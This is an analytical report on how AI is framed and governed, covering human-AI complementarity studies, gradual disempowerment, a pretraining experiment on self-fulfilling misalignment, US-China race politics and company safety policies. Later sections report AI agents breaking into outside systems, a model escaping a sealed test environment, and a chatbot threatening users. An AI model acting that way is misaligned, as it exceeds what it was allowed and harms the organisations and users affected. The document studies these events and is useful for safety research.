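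In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining human and AI answers improves accuracy. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception, and gave them to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a small group of people was right 49.9% of the time. Using the human answer when the AI seemed unsure raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

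People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have answered about 78% correctly. It was hard to tell when to choose the people's answer, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong.

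Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with some subjects but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. Experts might have done better than online volunteers, but GPT-5-mini was also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

There is also a mathematical reason why adding a person may not help. Suppose a person's forecasts typically have errors twice as large as a machine's, and neither is biased. A simple average of the two forecasts is more accurate than the machine's alone only if their errors have a correlation below −0.25, which means they tend to go in opposite directions. If both rely on the same news, their errors are more likely to go in the same direction. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives more general conditions of this kind and finds that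 current models don't naturally meet them in real forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

Given these results, replacing the cognitive framing with a friendlier one may not improve safety. A company can call its system a partner and require a person to approve every decision, but that person may approve almost everything, including the mistakes. Augmentation makes AI safer only if developers also help people notice when the AI is wrong.

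### Losing control suddenly or gradually

Comparing machines with people makes it easy to imagine the danger that machines might win. Concern about loss of control has led to calls for a pause and for limits on AI's abilities relative to people's. The comparison also draws attention to jobs, and in the survey experiments described earlier, warnings about lost jobs increased support for government action. In these respects, the cognitive framing is probably better for safety than the military one because it gives people a reason to slow down.

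But people could lose influence without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and several other researchers, argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. Each step can make sense on its own. A company that automates its decisions responds faster than its rivals, who then have to automate theirs.

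This resembles the Turing Trap, but the outcome is worse. In Brynjolfsson's account, power goes to the owners of the machines, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the owners may eventually lose it too, because an owner who overrules the machines falls behind one who doesn't. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, in which case the usual safety tests before release would find nothing wrong. Measures to prevent this include keeping people in important roles and tracking how much influence they still have.

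*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and investors, which a society might not be able to sustain if most people had lost their income. The scenarios also treat human influence as a by-product of labour, although pensioners in many countries have considerable political power without working. It is much less certain that voting rights would be enough to protect a whole population.

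O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from harms that are already happening, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. As evidence, he cites a 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which put its strongest obligations on the largest models, and a British task force concerned with extreme risks. He adds that companies benefit from warnings about superintelligence because they can present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build the technology.

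The motive is plausible for some executives, but it doesn't make the warnings false. O'Sullivan's examples show governments working on both kinds of harm. The executive order also covered discrimination and labour, and the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms alongside the risks of the most capable models. A better test would be whether spending on one kind of safety falls when spending on the other rises, but O'Sullivan gives no figures on this.

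The cognitive framing more clearly leaves out what happens while people and AI share the work. Research reviewed by Kulveit and colleagues suggests that the quality of the work depends heavily on how people use AI. In one study, non-experts who wrote their own material and asked AI for feedback produced work closer to expert quality. Experts who let the AI write the first draft did worse, because they stuck too closely to it. A test that only compares the AI's writing with a person's would miss both effects.

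### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Descriptions of AI could also affect safety without changing any human decision, because developers train language models on text that includes stories and articles about AI. A model trained on many accounts of machines turning against people might learn that this is how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

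Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They differed mainly in what they had read about AI:

- The first read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of evil non-human characters.
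- The third read ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AI systems face difficult choices and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents described situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

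| Training text | Questions matched by added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model was close to indifferent and the third model did not prefer to misbehave. The extra stories about bad AI had no effect on the other questions, but the much larger fall in the last row carried over to them, which suggests that the fourth model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

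Developers normally follow this stage with further training to make a model helpful and safe. After the same further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fourth model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such stories only near the end of the first stage, however, some of the harm lasted.

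The experiment is good evidence that what a small model reads about AI can change how it answers questions about AI, but much weaker evidence about what a large model would do when working on its own for hours. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, and their safety training was simpler than that of the leading companies. The filter also removed most discussion of AI, friendly or hostile, so the second model's improvement can't be attributed to the removal of text about hostile machines alone.

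Frightening material may not always make models worse. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that training a model on pictures of weapons and dangerous situations could make it more cautious.

The results give researchers little reason to stop writing about how AI might go wrong. Adding examples of good behaviour reduced misaligned answers far more than removing discussion of AI did, and it lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by only 2–4 percentage points. Many of the helpful documents also described the danger in detail and showed an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it.

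## Government records: the race argument and what was decided

Speeches, bills and executive orders are dated, so they can show whether talk of a race came before or after a decision. They show less about motives, because an official who always wanted fewer rules may give the same speech as one who is afraid of China. One useful way to test motives is to look at what governments did when the race argument counted against something they wanted.

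### How researchers analyse official language

*Mainframes*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, was an early attempt to measure how often people describe AI as a contest. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between governments or companies. They then classified each description by whether it was used to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or criticise the idea of a race.

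Most uses of the race framing were explanations. In the United States, the people who used it to motivate change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The distinction separates a senator who mentions a race to pass a bill from a reporter who describes one. But CSET studied news coverage, so it recorded what officials said only when a journalist reported it.

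*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 325 American news sources and compared four descriptions of AI. Only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the four.

| Description | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A world without work | 688 | 0.5% |
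| An economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but these figures are weak evidence about governments. About 30% of its uses came from three services that distribute press releases, so many were probably companies advertising themselves. The method also misses some race talk. The researchers searched for terms such as "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and Senator Cruz's remark about the way to beat China in "the AI race" contains none of the terms they list. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, criticizes research on political metaphors more broadly for inconsistent definitions and methods.

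Neither of the CSET studies looks at what governments decided. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* comes closer by reading speeches, orders, hearings and company submissions as parts of one argument, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. It needs three assumptions:

- A burst of speed now produces a lead that lasts.
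- Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

In the testing decision described earlier, the first assumption makes L large, the second makes r large, and the third is that r × L exceeds what the testing would save. The article disputes all three. The measured American lead of a few months supports its case against the first, unless automated research makes a short lead much more valuable. Its case against the second is less direct, because much of the research on whether regulation harms innovation is about environmental rules.

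A more basic limitation is that the article collects officials' statements that fit the race argument but can't show whether the argument changed their decisions.

### Washington in 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the White House said the order's onerous requirements threatened American technological leadership. But the Republican Party had already promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That promise didn't mention China, so the race argument probably gave Trump an additional reason for a decision he had already made.

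Biden also used the language of competition, saying in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI and that AI needed safeguards. The two presidents therefore shared the goal of beating China but made opposite decisions about the same order.

Senators from both parties also agreed on the goal at the "Winning the AI Race" hearing in May 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Cruz, a Republican, saying that America has to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The hearing produced no decision, but two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which its supporters said was necessary to avoid losing the arms race.

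Companies had asked for something similar in submissions to the White House that March. OpenAI argued that state laws could hinder economic competitiveness and undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A company that sells in all fifty states would prefer one set of rules even if it had no Chinese rivals. The argument about competition with China also predates the current rivalry over chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony contained a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

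The House vote is weak evidence that the race argument persuaded anyone, because the moratorium was a short passage in a very large tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. The clearest test of the race argument in Congress came on 1 July, when senators voted on the moratorium separately and removed it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since a compromise had just collapsed and some supporters gave up. Still, many Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, partly because they wanted to keep their states' laws protecting children and consumers.

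The administration tried again in December 2025, when Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the Senate vote had been a judgment about China, one would expect new evidence about China before the second attempt. The administration's persistence looks more like a settled preference for fewer state rules.

### State safety laws

In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Both laws apply to companies that the race argument was supposed to protect, and several of the leading ones are based in California.

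Worries about competitiveness may have affected how strict the laws are. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. Opponents said it would drive companies out of California and weaken America's lead. Newsom's stated objection was instead that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also applies mainly to large models, so this objection can't be the whole explanation. The companies' opposition, whether based on China or on cost, is a more likely reason that California ended up with disclosure rules.

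### The Action Plan and chip sales

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Trump had already set its aim in a January order, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so the decision to race came before the plan. *Winning the Race* recommended removing rules that hold back AI and considering a state's AI regulations when awarding it federal AI funding.

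The plan also called for a fair amount of safety work, including research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA that could be used in a biological weapon. These measures fit the military framing, since an army can't rely on a system that behaves unpredictably and a biological attack would threaten even the leading country. The framing seems to have influenced which safety work received support. The administration welcomed research and testing that help the United States stay ahead, but not binding conditions on when a company may release a model.

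Chip exports are a good test of whether the administration put the race first. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. By the estimates discussed earlier, large sales of advanced chips would shorten America's lead far more than safety testing would. Supporters of the sales replied that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and build up a competitor to Nvidia, so the policy may be consistent with trying to win the race. The government also kept other chip restrictions, which Quartz (2026) lists among the sources of tension between the two countries. But if the administration was willing to risk this much of the lead to sell chips, it could presumably have accepted the much smaller risk from safety testing.

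### Replies to calls for a slowdown

By September 2026, several American companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and some executives were calling for the industry to pace AI development. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they described would not happen. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites these remarks from a Reuters report.

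These are two separate arguments. Someone who believes the accidents won't happen has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so Trump's answer doesn't show that China made the difference.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a clearer example of the race argument in use. On the same day, according to an Axios report that Chen also relays, he accepted the need for guardrails to stop AI from running out of control. But he said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and warned that losing America's edge to China would be a "national security threat". If he meant what he said, a different view of China might have changed his position.

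### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed.

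The sentence about hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the incidents they disclosed probably contributed more to the accord than any change in Trump's view of China. He had described AI as a race with China sixteen days earlier, yet he still endorsed outside audits.

The race argument may have helped to keep the measures voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it raises the possibility of putting the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump's general dislike of regulation would explain these features equally well.

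If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord changes little, because a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond some embarrassment. The accord could do more in an assurance game, but a rival's audit gives a company little reassurance if the company can't read it.

### Renaming AI

Trump also signed an order that day directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". The stated reason in the order was that improving capabilities represented "a new era of Super Intelligence".

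This is an unusually pure example of framing because it changed only the name of a technology. It resembles the cognitive framing more than the military one, since the new name presents AI as surpassing human thinking and doesn't mention a rival country.

The United States and China reached an agreement that September. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the English text from China's State Council kept the old term, announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The commitments are otherwise almost identical, so the wording made no visible difference to what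 the two governments promised.

There is no good evidence yet of any effect on safety. TechSpot reports that Musk and Zuckerberg have started using the term, but this could just be a courtesy to the president. The accord can't be a result of the order, because Trump signed both on the same day and the dialogue with China had been planned for months.

The new name could still cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and officials who want special rules for such systems now need another word, because the government's term also covers spam filters. But a name that makes the technology sound powerful might make people more willing to regulate it. A survey experiment could test this by asking one group about rules for "AI" and another about identical rules for "SI".

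### Talks with China

The last official American-Chinese dialogue on AI before Trump's second term took place in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Two years later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together on AI's development and governance. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting reportedly planned for September as the countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

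On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give up anything in the competition. By the end of the week, Trump and Xi had agreed to create the incident channel and to hold the next round of the dialogue by November.

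Bessent justified the proposal by calling for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. In this case, describing China as a close competitor supported talking to it. American officials had earlier used the same rivalry to reject a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore one.

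The two governments may have wanted the talks for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China seemed to treat the earlier dialogue as a way to stabilise relations, much like past climate talks, while the Americans treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance. If that is still true, China might value the meetings even when they produce little, and could suspend them over an unrelated dispute.

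So far the agreement is thin. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working groups. Berkowitz notes that nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

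An incident channel mainly helps after something has gone wrong. It could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate cyberattack, which might avert a war, but it does not give anyone more time for testing. The dialogue could do more, because a shared standard for assessing models before deployment would reduce each side's fear that the other is skipping assessments. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to conduct such assessments for advanced models and how to maintain human oversight.

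The two countries continued to compete during the diplomacy. In July, Quartz reported that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

### China's plans and rules

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a strategic contest. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. At another session in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and also called for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety.

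The best evidence that competition affected a Chinese rule comes from 2023. The government published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July. Officials dropped a general requirement for advance approval and a demand that AI output be accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

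But according to the article, the evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial, because the government's internal debates are secret. The accuracy requirement was impossible to meet, so it would have needed changing even if no other country were developing AI. The government may also have wanted economic growth for its own sake. An advantage for Chinese companies could have been a purpose of the change or just a result of it.

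The final rules kept a good deal of oversight. Companies still had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under these requirements, which is some evidence against the claim that any pre-release check would mean losing the race. This evidence isn't conclusive, since they might have been closer without the rules.

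These checks are also a poor guide to how China would handle the most dangerous systems. They emphasise political content, and the 2023 rules apply only to products for the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without being subject to them. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI but is not binding.

On 14 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. Chen presents this as a reply to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted democratic countries to slow AI development only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. Guo was objecting to the hostility towards China. In the remarks Chen reports, he neither rejected nor endorsed a slowdown that would apply equally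 to both countries.

A statement to the press, relayed by a state newspaper, is weak evidence of policy. The Chinese government's agreements are more informative. Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, it accepted the incident channel and a date for the dialogue. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during the summit that AI must develop under human control. China hasn't committed to slowing down, but it is hard to argue that Beijing dismisses every warning about AI as an American trick.

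Earlier agreements are a reason for modest expectations. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, countries including the United States and China recognised the risks of frontier AI, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, their only binding commitment was to meet again. The article attributes this to great-power rivalry. But governments often prefer vague promises even when they are not rivals, so the weak text alone doesn't prove that rivalry was the cause.

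### Military use and the dispute with Anthropic

If race language lowers safety standards, that is especially important for weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some safety organisations are using the idea of an arms race to justify more risk than the armed forces would normally accept. It says that terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have precise meanings in safety engineering, but that AI developers apply them to much looser checks.

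Their main comparison is with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Starr did this work during the Cold War, so an arms race does not have to make people abandon such limits. He also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let society decide which ones to accept.

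Khlaaf and Myers West are right that standards can survive a rivalry, but the Cold War safety record was worse than they suggest. The Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert until 1968, despite several crashes. Khlaaf and Myers West also do not measure whether military AI standards have fallen, which would require comparing the failure rates officials accept for AI with those they accept for other equipment doing similar work.

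A Pentagon strategy issued in January 2026 is more direct evidence, because it told officials to accept that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of imperfect alignment. It also directed them to write contracts that allow any lawful use of AI systems.

The instruction about contracts conflicted with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it refused to drop these two limits. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

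Both sides appealed to national security. Amodei supported using AI to defend the United States against autocratic rivals, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Pentagon officials argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to permit. The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military could use AI, and officials could have made the same argument even if China had no AI industry.

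Fear of falling behind also does not easily explain the punishment. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The designation instead threatened Anthropic's business with other military suppliers and risked weakening one of America's leading developers. Hegseth had also been campaigning against "woke" AI, which gave him a reason unrelated to China to confront the company. Given the January strategy, the desire for speed probably contributed to the demand for looser terms, but the response to Anthropic's refusal looks more like an attempt to establish authority over a supplier.

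## Company records: competition and safety decisions

Governments have left most decisions about training and releasing frontier models to the companies that build them. Several of these companies have published safety promises and later rewritten them, so outsiders can compare the versions and see where the companies cited rivals as a reason to weaken their promises.

### OpenAI's charter

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

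In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful rival. A laggard without enmity has no reason to undercut the leader, so the leader can take every precaution. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and would work out the details case by case. The promise also excluded rivals that OpenAI considered reckless, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they say that a company can't slow down.

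### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google had developed chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but had been slow to release them. In December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told employees the company must move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google's management declared a "code red" the same month, according to the New York Times. By January the company was planning to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and had created a "green lane" to speed up fairness reviews.

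The technology had not become any safer in those few weeks, but a rival now had a hugely popular product that might threaten Google's search business. This is good evidence that competition made Google less cautious, but poor evidence about the effect of language, because its managers would have had the same reason to hurry if nobody had said "code red".

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, welcomed the contest. When it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The New York Times later reported that another Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Within ten days of the launch,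 Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

Google also rushed out its chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for it contained a factual mistake, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its release had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. The harm in both cases was mostly embarrassment, because these chatbots could do little except talk. Releasing a product first and fixing it later is a much worse plan when the product is an AI agent that can break into other people's computers.

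### Less time for testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This could explain some of the difference, but automation is not much help in finding dangers that nobody yet knows to look for, and one person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

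Both newspapers relied heavily on anonymous sources, who may have been the people most unhappy with the pace. But the reports are consistent with each other and with what the models of racing predict, and OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the timings.

### Clauses about rivals

Within days of the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, whatever other companies did. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

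The clause required OpenAI to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. OpenAI also had to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason for the clause was that its own precautions prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

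The strength of this reason depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an extra month of testing would reduce the chance of OpenAI's system causing one from 3% to 2%. If the two chances are independent, testing reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe from 22.4% to 21.6%, or by 0.8 percentage points. Without the rival, testing would reduce it by 1 point, so the rival's system removes only a fifth of the benefit.

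The argument is much stronger for misuse. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a terrorist and a rival's model helps, OpenAI's refusal achieves very little. A clause limited to misuse would have been easier to defend than one that also covers the risk of OpenAI losing control of its own system.

Anthropic had added a similar clause in October 2024, before OpenAI did, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind said that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company's safeguards depend on those of its competitors, one company's reckless release could allow all the others to weaken theirs.

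### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. The table shows how rivals became more important in successive versions. The last row is based on TIME's report on the 2026 revision.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals could change this |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outran its safety measures | It could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe |
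| October 2024 | Whenever a model passed a danger threshold without the required safeguards | It might lower the safeguards if another developer passed the threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | If it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | The promise to delay would not apply if a rival was ahead |

Before the last of these changes, Amodei contrasted Anthropic's record with that of other companies and said that "our commitments have held up pretty well" (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

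Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results and that governments had done little. Anthropic replaced its old promise with regular reports on its models' risks, a public list of safety goals, and a promise to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

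This is the clearest case of competition weakening a written commitment, because a company with a reputation for caution had little to gain from admitting it. The old policy also had a practical problem, since it would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its models from the most capable attackers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) cites RAND research suggesting that AI companies would probably need outside help to keep out a foreign government. But a company without rivals could have waited until it got that help.

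The new condition is also easy to escape, because two companies that each believe the other is slightly ahead can both continue. Anthropic made the change in the same month as its dispute with the Pentagon, but the revised policy did not change the two limits on military use that were in dispute.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks in August 2026. It then paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped after one of its models escaped a sealed test environment and reached the internet.

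By then OpenAI had had many accidents. According to Parrack, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour and cancelled the release of a model in September.

Neither the race nor the talk about it prevented OpenAI from pausing a second time once the accidents were serious enough. That pause began a week after President Trump answered a question about slowing down by saying that the United States was leading China, and while OpenAI's commercial rivals were still competing with it.

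In the testing decision described earlier, an escape raises the company's estimate of q₀, the chance of an accident if it carries on. It may also raise H, because regulators and customers will be less forgiving next time. OpenAI could have paused for these reasons even if it still thought losing its place would be very damaging. But a company that slows down only after an escape is relying on its first serious accident being survivable.

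### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would postpone the start of pretraining for its next frontier model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

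Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses.

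Six weeks is 45% of the shortest estimate of the American lead over China and 17% of the longest. But America loses that much of its lead only if Anthropic's next model would have been the best American model and no other American company keeps up the pace. The main risk to Anthropic is that OpenAI or Google will overtake it.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The wait would give its staff time to find dangerous behaviour before the model could affect its successors. Landymore reports that Amodei admitted this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.

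If Anthropic produced four such models a year, 14-day waits would total eight weeks and 60-day waits about 34 weeks. The real loss would be smaller, since its researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. The difference between the two periods is probably a rough sign of how much competition still limits what Anthropic will do alone, though Amodei may also have regarded 14 days as a first step.

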